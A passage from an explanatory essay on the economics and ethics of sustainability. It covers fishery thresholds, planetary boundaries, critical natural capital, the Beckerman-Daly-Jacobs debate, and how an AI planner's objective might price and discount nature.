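The stock recovers if a disease cuts it to 310 tonnes. If the disease cuts it to 290 tonnes, the boats can still land their full 84 tonnes a year for 19 years, but the fish run out in the 20th. A planner that monitored only the catch would detect no problem until then.

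The threshold also rises with the catch. If the boats catch 96 tonnes a year, the stock settles at 600 tonnes instead of 700, and the threshold rises from 300 to 400. The stock has fallen by a seventh, but its margin of safety has halved, from 400 tonnes to 200. If the catch stays above 100 tonnes a year, growth can never keep up and the stock collapses from any starting level.

In this model, fish stocks recover if the boats stop in time. Some ecosystems do not recover when the pressure ends, because the damaged state sustains itself. Trees in a rainforest return water to the air, and much of it falls again as rain. Losing trees means less rain, and a drier forest burns more easily, which kills more trees. Usubiaga-Liaño and Ekins cite forest turning into savannah and algae blooms in lakes as examples of such shifts. They note that not every ecosystem has a threshold.

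An average can hide the fact that one stock has fallen below its threshold. Suppose a country has two bays like this one, with stocks of 700 and 290 tonnes, and boats catch 84 tonnes a year in each. The average stock is 495 tonnes, well above the threshold, but the smaller stock will collapse. If both stocks were at 495 tonnes, both would recover to 700. A planner whose objective includes only the country's total fish stock, or its total value, would rate these two situations the same.

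### Planetary boundaries

In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed standards for the whole Earth. Their planetary boundaries framework covers nine processes that keep the planet stable. Arcadia's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) explains that the framework measures each process by one or two quantities, and reports that seven of the nine boundaries have been breached, most recently the one for ocean acidification.

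The Planetary Health Check (2026), the latest yearly assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, again finds that seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been crossed. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists four of the seven as high-risk: climate change, the condition of the living world, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen, and synthetic substances. The other three, land use, freshwater and ocean acidification, are in a zone of increasing risk. Ozone depletion and fine particles in the air, the two processes still within their boundaries, have improved over the past decade, according to *Seven of nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026).

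Crossing a boundary does not mean that a collapse has begun. For carbon dioxide, the framework sets the boundary at 350 parts per million and the start of high risk at 450. By 2025 the concentration had reached 423, as Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* reports. (The framework also measures the extra heat that human activity traps, so the rating for climate change does not depend on carbon dioxide alone.)

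Many boundaries also depend on judgement. Usubiaga-Liaño and Ekins acknowledge that some environmental standards reflect acceptable health risks, some reflect opinions about a safe distance from a tipping point, and some are "precautionary expert guesses". Someone who thinks nature is largely replaceable could reasonably ask why a guess should override a measured gain in jobs or income.

A defender of boundaries can reply that engineers also use judgement when they set a bridge's weight limit below the load that would break it. This reply is strong where scientists understand how the system would fail, as they do for coral reefs exposed to heat. It is weaker for synthetic substances, where the boundary is that industry should release no chemicals without adequate safety testing. That rule may be sensible, but it does not mark a point at which the Earth would change abruptly.

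Another objection is that global boundaries are the wrong scale for many decisions. Usubiaga-Liaño and Ekins regard freshwater availability as far more a local and regional issue than a planetary one. A town whose wells have run dry gains nothing from full rivers on another continent. The global figure for fine particles can also mask unsafe air in some regions. National and local standards can fill this gap, but they require separate research, since dividing a global boundary among countries would not show how much water a particular river needs.

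Warm-water coral reefs provide the strongest evidence that a major ecosystem is crossing a threshold. When the sea stays too hot, corals expel the algae that feed them and turn white. They can recover if the water soon cools, but they die if the heat lasts too long or returns too often. Between January 2023 and September 2025, heat severe enough to cause this bleaching affected about 84 per cent of the world's reef area.

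*Too big to fail* (Ranger, Philip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* concluded that warm-water coral reefs are now passing their thermal tipping point. The livelihoods of nearly a billion people depend on these reefs. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* names the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, major ocean currents and the Amazon rainforest as other systems with tipping points.

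### Systemically important natural systems

Ranger and colleagues, at the London School of Economics, propose a way to identify ecosystems whose decline could damage whole economies. They borrow the idea from bank regulators, who began after the 2008 financial crisis to designate banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. Ranger and colleagues would judge natural systems by similar criteria: size, reach across borders, connections with other systems, complexity, and how hard they are to replace.

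Ranger and colleagues' candidates include the rainforests of the Amazon, the Congo and Southeast Asia, northern forests, coral reefs, major food-growing regions, and river deltas such as the Mekong's. Some of these have no known planetary tipping point, but they argue that crossing a smaller, local threshold can still do serious economic harm, and may happen sooner. They present the idea as a starting point for debate. Designation would guide monitoring and investment but would not itself forbid anything.

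An economy can depend on forests in other countries, because trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and wind can carry it across borders before it falls as rain. Ranger and colleagues combined data on evaporation and rainfall with a dataset that tracks moisture through the atmosphere to estimate how much economic activity relies on rain from forests. Across more than 130 countries, over $5 trillion of activity a year relies on it directly, and almost $3 trillion more relies on it through supply chains. In Paraguay, 30 per cent of the economy depends on rain from the Amazon. In China and the United States, around 5 to 10 per cent of the economy depends on rain from forests.

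These figures do not measure what people would lose without the forests, which could be much less or much more. Suppose a farm grows crops worth $100,000 a year, and 40 per cent of its rain comes from a forest. By this kind of measure, $40,000 of its output depends on the forest. If that rain stopped, the farmer might switch to a hardier crop and lose only $15,000, or might lose the whole harvest because nothing will grow with so little water.

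A 2023 study by Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues, discussed by Ranger and colleagues, found that 30 to 44 per cent of the world's land area supplies 90 per cent of 14 kinds of benefit from nature. The study maps where these benefits come from now, but it does not assess whether people could replace them or how close the ecosystems are to a threshold.

Estimates of the economic loss from ecological damage can be far lower than estimates of how much output depends on nature. A 2026 intergovernmental assessment describes over half of world output as moderately or highly dependent on ecosystem services. In a 2021 study that Ranger and colleagues cite, Johnson and colleagues modelled a partial collapse of wild pollination, sea fisheries and timber from native forests. They estimated that it would reduce world output by 2.3 per cent by 2030, less than the world economy usually grows in a year. An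 optimist could take this as evidence that the economy can withstand even serious ecological damage.

That average hides large differences between countries. Losses reach 10 per cent in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and 51 countries would lose between 10 and 20 per cent. The study also left out water supply and soil erosion. Ranger and colleagues add a more basic criticism from Marsden and colleagues that models of this kind assume nearly perfect substitution and ignore tipping points. A model that assumes people can replace most of what they lose will show small losses, so its results cannot be independent evidence that nature is replaceable.

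### Which stocks are critical

A stable climate is the strongest candidate for critical natural capital. People can adapt to some warming with seawalls and air conditioning, but they have no substitute for a stable climate as a whole. Much of the damage from losing it would be irreversible on any timescale that matters to the people affected, and it could reach every country.

The ozone layer is nearly as clear a case of critical natural capital, since nothing else could shield all life on land from ultraviolet radiation. It is in much less danger, because countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy it. Ekins and colleagues observe that this agreement did not come from a detailed cost-benefit analysis. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals, which was far easier than finding a substitute for the ozone layer would have been.

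Forests that supply rain to a whole region are also strong candidates for critical natural capital. Ranger and colleagues argue that no human-made capital can take over the Amazon's recycling of moisture, whereas infrastructure can partly replace water purification. The case for coral reefs is mixed. Their loss may be irreversible and would affect many people, but seawalls can protect coasts and farms can supply other food, at least for those who can afford them.

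The case for treating biodiversity as critical natural capital is stronger for working ecosystems than for single species. Ekins and colleagues think many species may be redundant, meaning their habitat would function without them, but warn that scientists cannot reliably tell in advance which ones. A planner that removed species one at a time because each seemed dispensable could end up with an ecosystem that no longer works.

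Whether freshwater, soils and fish stocks are critical depends largely on location. An aquifer may be critical to inland farmers who have no other water, while a rich coastal city could replace the same amount by desalinating seawater. A single national rule for water would protect too much in some places and too little in others.

The case for classing individual mineral deposits as critical is weak, because people can usually mine another deposit, recycle what they have or switch to a different material. Usubiaga-Liaño and Ekins know of no scientifically justified standard for how fast to extract metals or fossil fuels, although burning fossil fuels threatens the climate. The case is also weak for timber plantations, since people can replant them. The same is true of the Nakivubo swamp's role in cleaning Kampala's water, as long as the city keeps paying for a working treatment plant.

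These tests do not fit a sacred grove or a much-loved landscape very well. Nothing could replace such a place for the people who care about it, and its destruction may be permanent, but losing it would not endanger anyone's food, water or health. Ekins and colleagues still include these places among the things people should preserve. That is a judgement about what people owe one another, including those not yet born, and no measurement of an ecosystem could establish it.

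## Whether future people can be compensated for lost nature

The case for letting other capital replace nature depends on a moral argument with three premises:

- We owe future people the capacity to live as well as we do.
- Nature matters because of what it contributes to human well-being.
- Other capital can make the same contribution.

If all three claims are true, a generation that cuts down a forest and leaves enough machines and knowledge in its place has wronged nobody. Anyone who wants to protect the forest regardless has to reject at least one of the claims.

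### A total or particular things

In *Sustainability*, a 1991 lecture, Solow argues that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. A UNESCO document had called on every generation to leave water, air and soil as pure as it found them. Solow replies that this would rule out mining, roads, dams and piers, and that few people would want to live in such a world anyway. He argues that our duty is to leave the future "the option or the capacity to be as well off as we are", which does not require preserving any particular species of owl or fish, or any particular tract of forest. In his view, a society that uses up something irreplaceable should provide a substitute of equal value, which could be technology or knowledge.

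Solow used North Sea oil as an example. In his view, Britain spent its share on consumption and unemployment, while Norway tried to invest a large part of the proceeds. Both countries were using up the oil, but only Britain was clearly failing in its duty to future people.

Daly proposes a different duty. He suggests that future generations own a share of the earth's natural capital, and that a rule keeping it intact protects their property. Similarly, if a house-sitter sold the owner's piano and left a more valuable set of tools, the owner would still have a complaint.

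Even if future people own the oil, Daly would let people today use it as fast as they develop renewable substitutes, provided they invest the money they set aside in new energy supplies or energy efficiency. Investing in law schools or medical research would not meet this condition, though it would count toward Solow's duty. Future people might well prefer a cure for dementia to more solar panels, so compensating them with energy can leave them worse off, but it means we don't have to guess how they would compare the two.

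Solow and Daly both say that what future people make of their lives is none of our business. Solow concludes that we should leave them a general capacity and let them choose, while Daly concludes that we should leave them natural capital, because he thinks they will be unable to produce much without it. They disagree about our duty partly because they disagree about whether machines can replace nature.

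Solow's duty may require little of a society that expects rich descendants. If technology will make people in 2100 five times as rich as we are, we could invest nothing, use up a good deal of nature and still leave them better off, as long as income makes up for the loss. The Oxford economist Wilfred Beckerman (1994), in *'Sustainable Development': Is it a Useful Concept?*, recalls a similar result from Solow's earlier work. When Solow applied John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst-off to successive generations, he found that a society with advancing technology should run down its capital. An AI planner that forecast very fast growth could likewise conclude that society should run down its forests.

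In *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, Solow (1992) does not treat this duty to the future as the only reason to preserve things. He accepts that people should keep some unique places, such as Yosemite and the Lincoln Memorial, for their own sake. If designers wrote only the duty to the future into a planner's objective, they would leave these places out.

### Nature valued for itself

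Some people believe that a forest has intrinsic value, meaning that it matters even if nobody benefits from it. If they are right, making future people richer does not fully make up for losing the forest, because the loss is not only a loss to people.

Solow concedes that many environmental assets have a claim to intrinsic value. He says people can dispute whether a particular asset is irreplaceable, but if it is, reasoning about trade-offs does not apply to it. He considers most routine resources, such as useful minerals, desirable only for what they do.

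In *How Would you Like your 'Sustainability', Sir?*, Beckerman (1995) allows that animal rights or intrinsic value in nature might justify strict protection, but insists that this position needs an argument. That is fair, but the view that only human well-being counts is also a moral claim and needs an argument too.

Strong sustainability may disappoint people who value nature for itself. Holland observes in *Getting the Measure of Sustainability* that the weak and strong positions, as economists usually state them, both aim to maintain human welfare and differ only on the factual question of whether human-made capital can replace natural capital. The strong position therefore protects nature only where people need it, and it would protect some human-made things, such as the wheel, for the same reason.

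Holland gives the example of a sea restocked with genetically engineered fish. If catches don't fall, an economist who measures natural capital by its yield will find no decline. Yet wild species that compete with the new fish may have to be removed, and the sea would then lose the wildness that some people valued in it.

Holland suggests keeping a physical inventory of nature instead. This avoids prices but makes it hard to calculate a total. Nobody knows whether three hens and four blackbirds are more nature than four hens and three blackbirds, or how to add an ozone layer to either. Holland thinks people might compare inventories by judgement, without a total, as investors compare portfolios. He also admits that protecting everything on the list could take money from more urgent causes, such as clean drinking water.

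### Values with no common measure

Another objection is that, although nature matters to people, its value cannot be measured on the same scale as the value of other goods. *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill, 1998) traces this idea to a debate about economic planning that began after the First World War.

The philosopher Otto Neurath imagined two factories that make the same amount of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tonnes of coal, the other 300 workers and 40 tonnes. In a market, the cheaper factory wins. A planner without market prices has to decide what the extra 60 tonnes of coal would be worth to later generations. That depends on whether water or solar power will replace coal, and on how seriously the planner takes the possibility that people will one day freeze without it. Neurath saw no way to compare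 such plans in a single unit.

The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek replied that planning without a common unit of value could not be rational. They had a point, because every choice implies something about exchange rates. A planner who picks the second factory uses 100 more workers to save 60 tonnes of coal, and so treats a tonne as worth at least 1.67 workers.

Martinez-Alier and colleagues answer that people can weigh different considerations and choose rationally without a single scale that ranks every option. They point out that a good economist is not necessarily a good person, because "good" means something different in each case. Similarly, a valley can be a good habitat and a poor site for a farm, and there may be no fact about how good it is overall.

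Beckerman denies that economists ever thought food, music and scenery provide the same kind of satisfaction. Their theory requires only that people can rank different combinations of goods, as they do whenever they shop. This answers the charge that economists believe in a single substance called utility, but not the claim that some combinations cannot be ranked.

Suppose a resident of Kampala cannot say whether a swamp or a new school would be better for the neighbourhood. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding one desk to the school would make it the better option. Often the resident would still be unable to choose, which suggests that they have no common scale for the two. An economist could reply that the resident does rank them but is unsure of the ranking, and this test cannot rule that out.

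Beckerman later moved closer to his critics. Martinez-Alier and colleagues quote a 1997 article in which he and Joanna Pasek reject the idea that the environment has a unique intrinsic value, but accept that people often have ethical reasons for preserving it that are not commensurate with the value of ordinary goods. The Uwa people of Colombia, for example, declared their land sacred to keep oil companies out, refusing to name any price for it rather than naming a high one.

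A planner whose objective is a single number has difficulty here because it must rank every pair of outcomes, including pairs that people cannot rank. Martinez-Alier and colleagues recommend multicriteria evaluation, which scores each option separately on matters such as income, landscape and biodiversity. They accept money values among these scores, but do not believe that an algorithm should choose between the options. An AI planner designed this way would set out the options and leave the choice to people. That would be slow for everyday decisions, but more reasonable for deciding whether to drain a wetland.

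### Replacing a function and compensating a person

The premise that other capital can make the same contribution as nature combines two claims, which DesRoches (2019) separates in *Some Truths Don't Matter*. A functional substitute does the same job as the thing it replaces. A welfare substitute leaves a person at least as well off, by that person's own preferences.

A treatment plant could clean water in place of the Nakivubo swamp, which would make it a functional substitute for that service. It would not be a welfare substitute for someone who fished there and now has neither fish nor a share of the new income. A large enough payment might leave that person as well off as before, even though it would not replace the swamp's role in cleaning water. But no payment could compensate people for losing breathable air, because they would die.

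In ordinary life, compensation goes to the person who suffered the loss. Neither evidence about engineering nor an increase in total capital can therefore show that future people would be compensated. The new factories may belong to one family while another family's grandchildren lose the fishery.

Michael Jacobs, an environmental economist who replied to Beckerman alongside Daly, doubts that money can compensate for every loss, even when it reaches the right people. He argues that people have several distinct needs, and that more of one cannot make up for the absence of another. Beckerman again replies that people trade different satisfactions all the time. He is right that people can trade one kind of satisfaction for another, since many would skip a concert for a good dinner. But Jacobs needs only the narrower claim that such trades stop working when a need is badly unmet, as no number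 of concerts could compensate someone for starving.

Some historical evidence supports the optimists. In *Beyond the environmentalist's paradox and the debate on weak versus strong sustainability*, Ang and Van Passel (2012) discuss a finding by Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues that human well-being rose even as ecosystem services declined. This suggests that people, on average, gained more than they lost. The finding cannot show that everyone who lost out was compensated, or that the gains would also outweigh much larger losses.

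Tastes also change. Holland notes that in 1724 Daniel Defoe found part of the Yorkshire Dales terrifying, whereas people now prize it for its beauty. Our decisions help shape what later generations will value, and we could even change their tastes deliberately. A planner that measured compensation by satisfaction could then succeed, by its own measure, by raising people who do not care about forests. Although Beckerman is right that few people lose sleep over the extinction of the dinosaurs, people can be deprived of something they do not miss, as those who have never heard music are.

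### Beckerman's dilemma

The journal *Environmental Values* published the best-known exchange on these questions in 1994 and 1995. Beckerman opened it by arguing against both versions of sustainability. He called the strong version morally repugnant because it would require preserving every one of several million species of beetle, using money that could have brought clean water and sanitation to poor countries. Supporters of the weak version had to say how many schools or machines make up for a lost forest, and he thought their only available answer was "enough to maintain human welfare". In that case, he argued, society should maximise welfare, and the concept of sustainability adds nothing to that goal.

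He also attacked the idea that welfare must never decline. One career might pay 40 a year for life, while another pays 70, falls to 50 for a few years and then rises to 80. The second pays more in every year, so it would be absurd to reject it because of the dip.

Beckerman also argues that weak sustainability could not serve as a constraint on maximising welfare. Relaxing a constraint would allow more of whatever one is trying to maximise. Wages are a constraint on a firm, for example, because it could make more profit if it could pay lower wages. But weak sustainability already permits every exchange that maintains welfare, so he sees no conflict between following it and maximising welfare.

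Daly and Jacobs both accepted Beckerman's case against weak sustainability, but El Serafy's *In Defence of Weak Sustainability* defended the concept.

A good reason to resist the charge of redundancy is that often one generation gains and another loses, whereas in the career example the second path is better at every point. Suppose one plan gives four successive generations well-being of 100, 100, 100 and 10, and another gives them 70 each. The first plan has the higher total, 310 against 280, but it leaves the last generation far worse off than the others.

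Beckerman would allow society to give less weight to extra well-being when people already have a lot of it. For example, if a planner adds up the square roots of well-being levels, the first plan scores 33.2 and the second 33.5, so it chooses the second. A sustainability rule is redundant here only because taking square roots already favours the second plan. A planner told to maximise the simple total would choose the first plan unless a rule against decline prevented it.

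### The answers of Daly and Jacobs

Daly responded to the dilemma by defending strong sustainability, which he denied was repugnant. Beckerman had attacked only the "absurdly strong" version, which Daly also rejected. Daly proposed maximising present welfare while keeping natural capital intact. Keeping it intact limits present welfare, so the requirement meets Beckerman's own definition of a constraint.

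Daly's reason for the constraint was that natural and human-made capital are complements, meaning that people need both and whichever is scarcer limits production. The number of fish left in the sea now limits the catch, so more boats would not increase it. He added that if the two kinds of capital were nearly perfect substitutes, people would have had no reason to build any machines, because nature had already supplied an equivalent. This disproves near-perfect substitution, but the two could still be partial substitutes to widely varying degrees.

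Jacobs replied that strong sustainability protects nature's functions, so individual parts of nature may change as long as those functions continue. He then gave what he called two and three-quarter responses to the beetle example.

Jacobs first conceded that sustainability contains no rule for choosing between two environmental goals, so the choice has to rest on another principle, such as relieving suffering. His second response was that most environmentalists hold several moral principles and weigh them against each other. Faced with Beckerman's choice between beetles and drinking water, Jacobs would pick the water. His third response, which he counted as only three-quarters of one because a conflict remains possible in theory, was that such choices are rare in practice. He argued that the poorest people often depend directly on nature, and that governments could pay for both beetles and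 water out of their spending on arms.

Jacobs also challenged Beckerman's use of discounting, which gives future consumption less weight than present consumption. Beckerman did not want to discount future people's welfare, but argued that they will be richer and so will gain less from each extra unit of consumption. Jacobs pointed out that they may have more goods but less nature. If so, an extra hectare of forest would mean more to them than to us, and should be given more weight.

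### Beckerman's reply

Beckerman focused on the exceptions that Daly and Jacobs allowed. Daly would allow mining if people were starving, and Jacobs would give up the beetle for clean water, but neither had stated a principle for when to make an exception. Beckerman suspected that they were comparing how much each option contributes to human satisfaction, as he would. He imagined delegates at an ecological economics conference who could order their sustainability weak or strong, like tea, but couldn't say how much substitutability they wanted.

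An exception does not show that welfare is the only value. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life may still think promises matter in their own right. But the complaint is serious for anyone designing an AI planner. Jacobs can leave hard cases to human judgement, whereas designers must either write the exceptions down or have the planner stop and ask a person.

Beckerman also accused Daly of confusing two meanings of "complement". Farm workers and machines can replace each other in producing a given harvest, yet a farm that expands may need more of both. Similarly, natural and synthetic rubber are close substitutes, and people produce both. Beckerman is right that needing more of two things as output grows does not prove that neither can replace the other. But this does not show that production could continue once one of them is gone, and Daly's main worry was that it could not.

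Beckerman expected markets to prevent that outcome. As a resource runs short, its price rises, so people use less of it and develop alternatives. Long before coal ran out, he wrote, it would be so expensive that people would wear it as jewellery. This is plausible for coal, which has a price, but much less so for wild pollinators or a stable climate. Beckerman had acknowledged in his first article that markets mismanage biodiversity and greenhouse gases.

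To argue that discounting is fair, he imagined a medical advance that allowed everyone alive today to live for another two hundred years. He argued that we would still use a discount rate to choose investments, because that would give us the most goods over our lifetimes. He concluded that future people cannot complain of unfairness, since we are treating them exactly as we would treat ourselves.

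This is a good argument for investing where returns are highest, but it doesn't show that those returns can replace nature. Someone who expected to live for two centuries would also hesitate to sell the only well within reach, whatever interest the money would earn. And people not yet born cannot agree to the trade, as people can when they give up their own future comfort.

### The claims of today's poor

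The problem Beckerman raised with his beetle example remains even if strong sustainability protects far less than he supposed, because leaving a forest standing may still deny somebody farmland, fuel or a job today. Holland, who is sympathetic to conservation, admits that uncertainty about ecosystems is a weak argument to offer people who see misery now and believe that using up some nature would relieve it.

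Solow sees an inconsistency in worrying about future generations while ignoring poor people alive today. Sustainability is about sharing well-being fairly between people, and it would be odd if fairness applied only between generations. Speaking in 1991, when Chinese people were much poorer than Americans, he asked how anyone could tell them not to burn coal on the grounds that the carbon dioxide might harm somebody in 50 or 100 years.

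The objection applies to weak sustainability as well. A poor country that follows the Hartwick rule must invest all its oil rents, even if its people are hungry. Solow recognises that poor people need consumption now while sustainability calls for investment, and he says he has no idea how to resolve the conflict in practice.

The strength of the objection depends on who bears the loss. Suppose that protecting a wetland costs a city 2 billion shillings a year in lost development. If the city raises the money by taxing luxury imports, the poor may lose nothing. If it evicts the families who farm the wetland's edge, those families bear most of the loss. Clearing the wetland could also hurt the poor, since at Nakivubo poor residents were among those who used the wetland's crops, papyrus and fish. A planner could distinguish these cases if its objective gave more weight to the poor, but not if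 it simply added up everyone's income. With the weighted objective, it might accept some protections and reject others.

### Whether the two positions collapse into one

DesRoches argues that strong sustainability is probably true but makes no difference to policy. He first defines a basic ecological condition for a person, at a given time and place, as something whose removal would soon end that person's existence if everything else stayed the same. Oxygen and a minimum supply of water are examples. If chemists invented a synthetic liquid that did everything water does in the body, and people had access to it, water would no longer qualify.

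If people cannot survive without certain natural conditions, some natural capital has no substitute, as strong sustainability holds. But losing those conditions would also destroy production and welfare, because people would die, so supporters of weak sustainability would oppose it too. Both sides would therefore protect the same critical stocks, and their disagreement would disappear in practice.

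The argument is sound within its definition of critical natural capital, but that definition covers very little. A stable climate would probably not qualify for most people, since they would not die soon after losing it. Coral reefs, most forests and nearly all species would not qualify either. These are the parts of nature that the two sides argue about. DesRoches acknowledges that other definitions of critical natural capital might make strong sustainability matter for policy.

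People who agree in principle may also disagree in practice. Two governments could both be determined to preserve whatever their people need to survive, but one could still drain an aquifer because it wrongly believed desalination would replace the water in time.

DesRoches assumes that decision-makers are committed to sustainable development, and so will protect what people need for their welfare to last. An AI planner that maximises output has no such commitment and will protect only what output depends on.

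When people do most of the work, protecting output also tends to protect people, because sick or dead workers produce little. Automation weakens this connection. Suppose that each 1 per cent fall in total work reduces output by about 0.6 per cent. A new industry would raise output by 2 per cent, but its air pollution would leave a tenth of human workers unable to work. If people do all the work, the pollution reduces output by about 6 per cent, and a planner that maximises output rejects the industry. If AI systems do 95 per cent of the work, total work falls by only 0.5 per cent and output by about 0.3 per cent, so the planner approves the industry, even though it harms just as many people.

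A planner that measures welfare correctly may still fail to sustain it if its objective discounts future welfare, as the objective in Dasgupta and Heal's model does. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a loss of 1,000 units of welfare a century from now counts as less than 8 today. The planner would accept that loss in return for 10 units now, even if its forecasts correctly showed exactly which people would suffer and that nothing could compensate them.

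## Putting a price on nature in the objective

Most of what a forest or fishery can provide lies in the future, so a planner's discount rate matters more for nature than for goods that people use up within a year. To weigh nature against income, a planner needs a price for each natural stock today and a rule for how that price changes over time.

### What an accounting price depends on

Suppose one more hectare of wetland would provide water cleaning worth 30 a year for ever. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, its accounting price is 30/0.03, or 1,000. If people would also enjoy walks there worth 15 a year, the price is 1,500, but only if the objective counts enjoyment. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, both prices halve. The same wetland can therefore have different accounting prices, depending on which benefits the objective counts and how heavily it discounts future ones.

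Accounting prices are central to the Dasgupta Review, a study of the economics of biodiversity that the UK Treasury commissioned and published in 2021. Dasgupta's *Accounting Prices and Inclusive Wealth* (2024), a chapter in the later book edition, derives these prices using an imagined social evaluator who chooses consumption and investment to maximise the present value of well-being across generations. An AI planner with a good model of the economy and its ecosystems could do the same calculation.

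In *Nature as an Asset* (2024), Dasgupta states a theorem that social well-being is at its maximum if and only if inclusive wealth is. The theorem holds for any conception of well-being, because each conception produces its own accounting prices. Designers who tell a planner to maximise inclusive wealth therefore still have to choose a conception of well-being.

### Estimates and national accounts

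Economists can ask people what a walk in the park is worth to them. Other benefits reach people indirectly, as when a wetland filters water or soil renews itself. Dasgupta explains that to value these, economists need to know how the ecosystem regenerates and what it contributes to production. The Nakivubo study avoided some of this work by calculating what it would cost to replace the swamp.

A natural service's share of the economy is a poor guide to its price. Breathable air, for example, has no share of GDP because nobody buys it. Dasgupta cites an estimate that pollinators contribute £510–690 million a year to British farming, about 5 per cent of farm output but 0.03 per cent of GDP. Neither percentage shows how much people would lose if pollinators became scarcer.

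Britain's statistics office, the ONS, released natural capital accounts in December 2025 that valued 16 ecosystem services at £41 billion for 2023 and the natural assets that supply them at £1.6 trillion. Health benefits from outdoor recreation made up nearly a third of the asset total. The ONS calls these figures a partial or minimum valuation because they leave out some services, including flood protection.

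These accounts make nature more visible to governments, but a planner could not safely use their values as accounting prices. Nobody could live without water, yet the accounts gave Britain's water supply a negative value in 2023 because the cost of capital had risen. If water companies earn 10, spend 7 on running costs and need 4 to cover the cost of their capital, the accounts value the water at −1.

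The value of the cooling effect of parks and lakes fell from £1,016 million in 2023 to £486 million in 2024, partly because 2024 had fewer hot days. A planner that maximised the total value of ecosystem services could raise that total by making summers hotter.

Many governments do not use even rough figures for the value of nature. According to Systemiq's *Making Natural Capital Count* (2025), most countries make economic decisions as if natural capital were worth nothing.

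### Why the price of nature rises

Even a correct price goes out of date if the economy grows and nature does not. The constant-elasticity formula for welfare shows how quickly. The price of nature, measured in consumption, is the extra welfare from one more unit of nature divided by the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption. With consumption C, nature E and a weight of w on consumption, this works out as

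P = ((1 − w)/w) × (C/E)^(1/σ)

The price therefore depends on how plentiful consumption is relative to nature. If the ratio C/E rises by 1 per cent, the price rises by about 1/σ per cent. When consumption grows at a rate g_C and nature at a rate g_E, the ratio grows at g_C − g_E, so

growth rate of P = (g_C − g_E)/σ

If other goods can replace nature perfectly, σ is infinite and the price never changes. The harder nature is to replace, the faster its price rises as it becomes scarcer relative to other goods.

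Drupp and colleagues estimated that income per person grew by 1.82 per cent a year between 1993 and 2016, while ecosystem services shrank by 1.01 per cent a year. The gap is 2.83 percentage points. Dividing it by their elasticity of substitution of 1.7 gives a price rise of about 1.7 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.40 to 1.92. (The two figures of 1.7 match by coincidence.)

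The figure for nature's decline is rough. It is the simple average of five trends:

- forest area, which fell by 0.11 per cent a year
- an index of wildlife populations, which fell by 2.84 per cent
- an index of extinction risk, which worsened by 0.42 per cent
- air quality, which worsened by 0.16 per cent
- the remaining room for warming below 2 °C, which shrank by 1.50 per cent

The wildlife index accounts for more than half of the total. Excluding it would put nature's decline at about 0.5 per cent a year and the rise in its price at about 1.4 per cent. Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to combine such measures.

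They also applied the rule to the World Bank's 2021 wealth accounts, which value forest services other than timber over 100 years at a discount rate of 4 per cent. Forest area is shrinking slowly, so the price of these services rises by only 1.28 per cent a year. That still makes them 47 per cent more valuable per hectare after 30 years than the World Bank assumed, and 260 per cent more valuable after 100 years. Over the whole period, the adjustment raises their value by 40 per cent, with a range of 20 to 65 per cent given uncertainty about the elasticity.

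For ecosystem services as a whole, the increase is 58 per cent at a discount rate of 4 per cent and 97 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent. A lower rate makes the increase larger because it gives more weight to distant years, when the price has risen most.

### Discounting nature

Suppose a forest will provide a service in 50 years that would be worth 100 at today's prices. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 100 in 50 years is worth 100/1.03^50 now, or about 23. If the price of the service rises by 1.7 per cent a year, the service will be worth about 232 when it arrives, which is about 53 now. A planner that ignored the rise would give up the service for any present gain above 23.

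The result is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution. The table keeps the gap in growth rates at 2.83 points and the discount rate at 3 per cent.

| Elasticity σ | Yearly rise in nature's price | Value now of the service in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0% | 23 |
| 1.7 | 1.7% | 53 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 92 |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 358 |
| 0.4 | 7.1% | About 700 |

In the last two rows, the price grows at a higher rate than the discount rate, so the later a service arrives, the more it is worth today. A planner with an endless horizon would therefore put an infinite value on a hectare that provided the service for ever. A sceptic could reasonably object that no gap in growth rates lasts for ever.

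Designers can get the same result by discounting nature at a lower rate than other goods. Discounting nature at 3 per cent while its price rises by 1.7 per cent a year is roughly the same as discounting it at 1.3 per cent with no price rise. Designers should use only one of these methods, since using both would count nature's growing scarcity twice.

Some governments already make adjustments of this kind. Dutch guidance tells analysts to assume that the price of ecosystem services rises by 1 per cent a year unless there is reason to use another figure. For related reasons, Britain discounts health benefits at a rate 2 percentage points below the rate for other benefits.

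The price should rise faster still if people have a minimum need for nature, because only the amount above the minimum counts. In the earlier example, that minimum was a tenth of present nature. With the growth rates above and an income elasticity of 0.59, the price would then rise by 1.7 per cent a year at first, 2.3 per cent when nature had fallen to a fifth of its present level, and 7.6 per cent when it had fallen to 11 per cent. A planner that extrapolated from today's rate would miss most of this increase.

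### When selling the whole stock pays best

Dasgupta judges an asset by its rate of return, which is its yield plus any rise in its price. In one of his examples, a tract of timberland costs £500,000 and brings in £20,000 a year, while the same money would earn 5 per cent elsewhere. The land is an equally good investment only if its price also rises by £5,000 a year. Investors who expect a smaller rise will do better to sell.

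In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark applied this reasoning to animal populations such as whales. He showed that even a sole owner, who bears the whole loss, might make the most money by killing every animal. People had usually blamed overhunting on open access, where nobody has a reason to leave animals for others to catch. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, quotes Clark's condition for this result, which is that the discount rate must be more than twice the population's maximum rate of reproduction. The result also assumes that the owner maximises the present value of profits, that each animal sells for the same price however many the owner sells at once, and that catching the last ones is still profitable.

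If animals cost nothing to catch, extinction is the most profitable choice whenever the discount rate exceeds the animals' maximum growth rate. Clark's condition is stricter because it allows for animals becoming more expensive to catch as they grow scarce, which gives the owner some reason to leave more of them alive.

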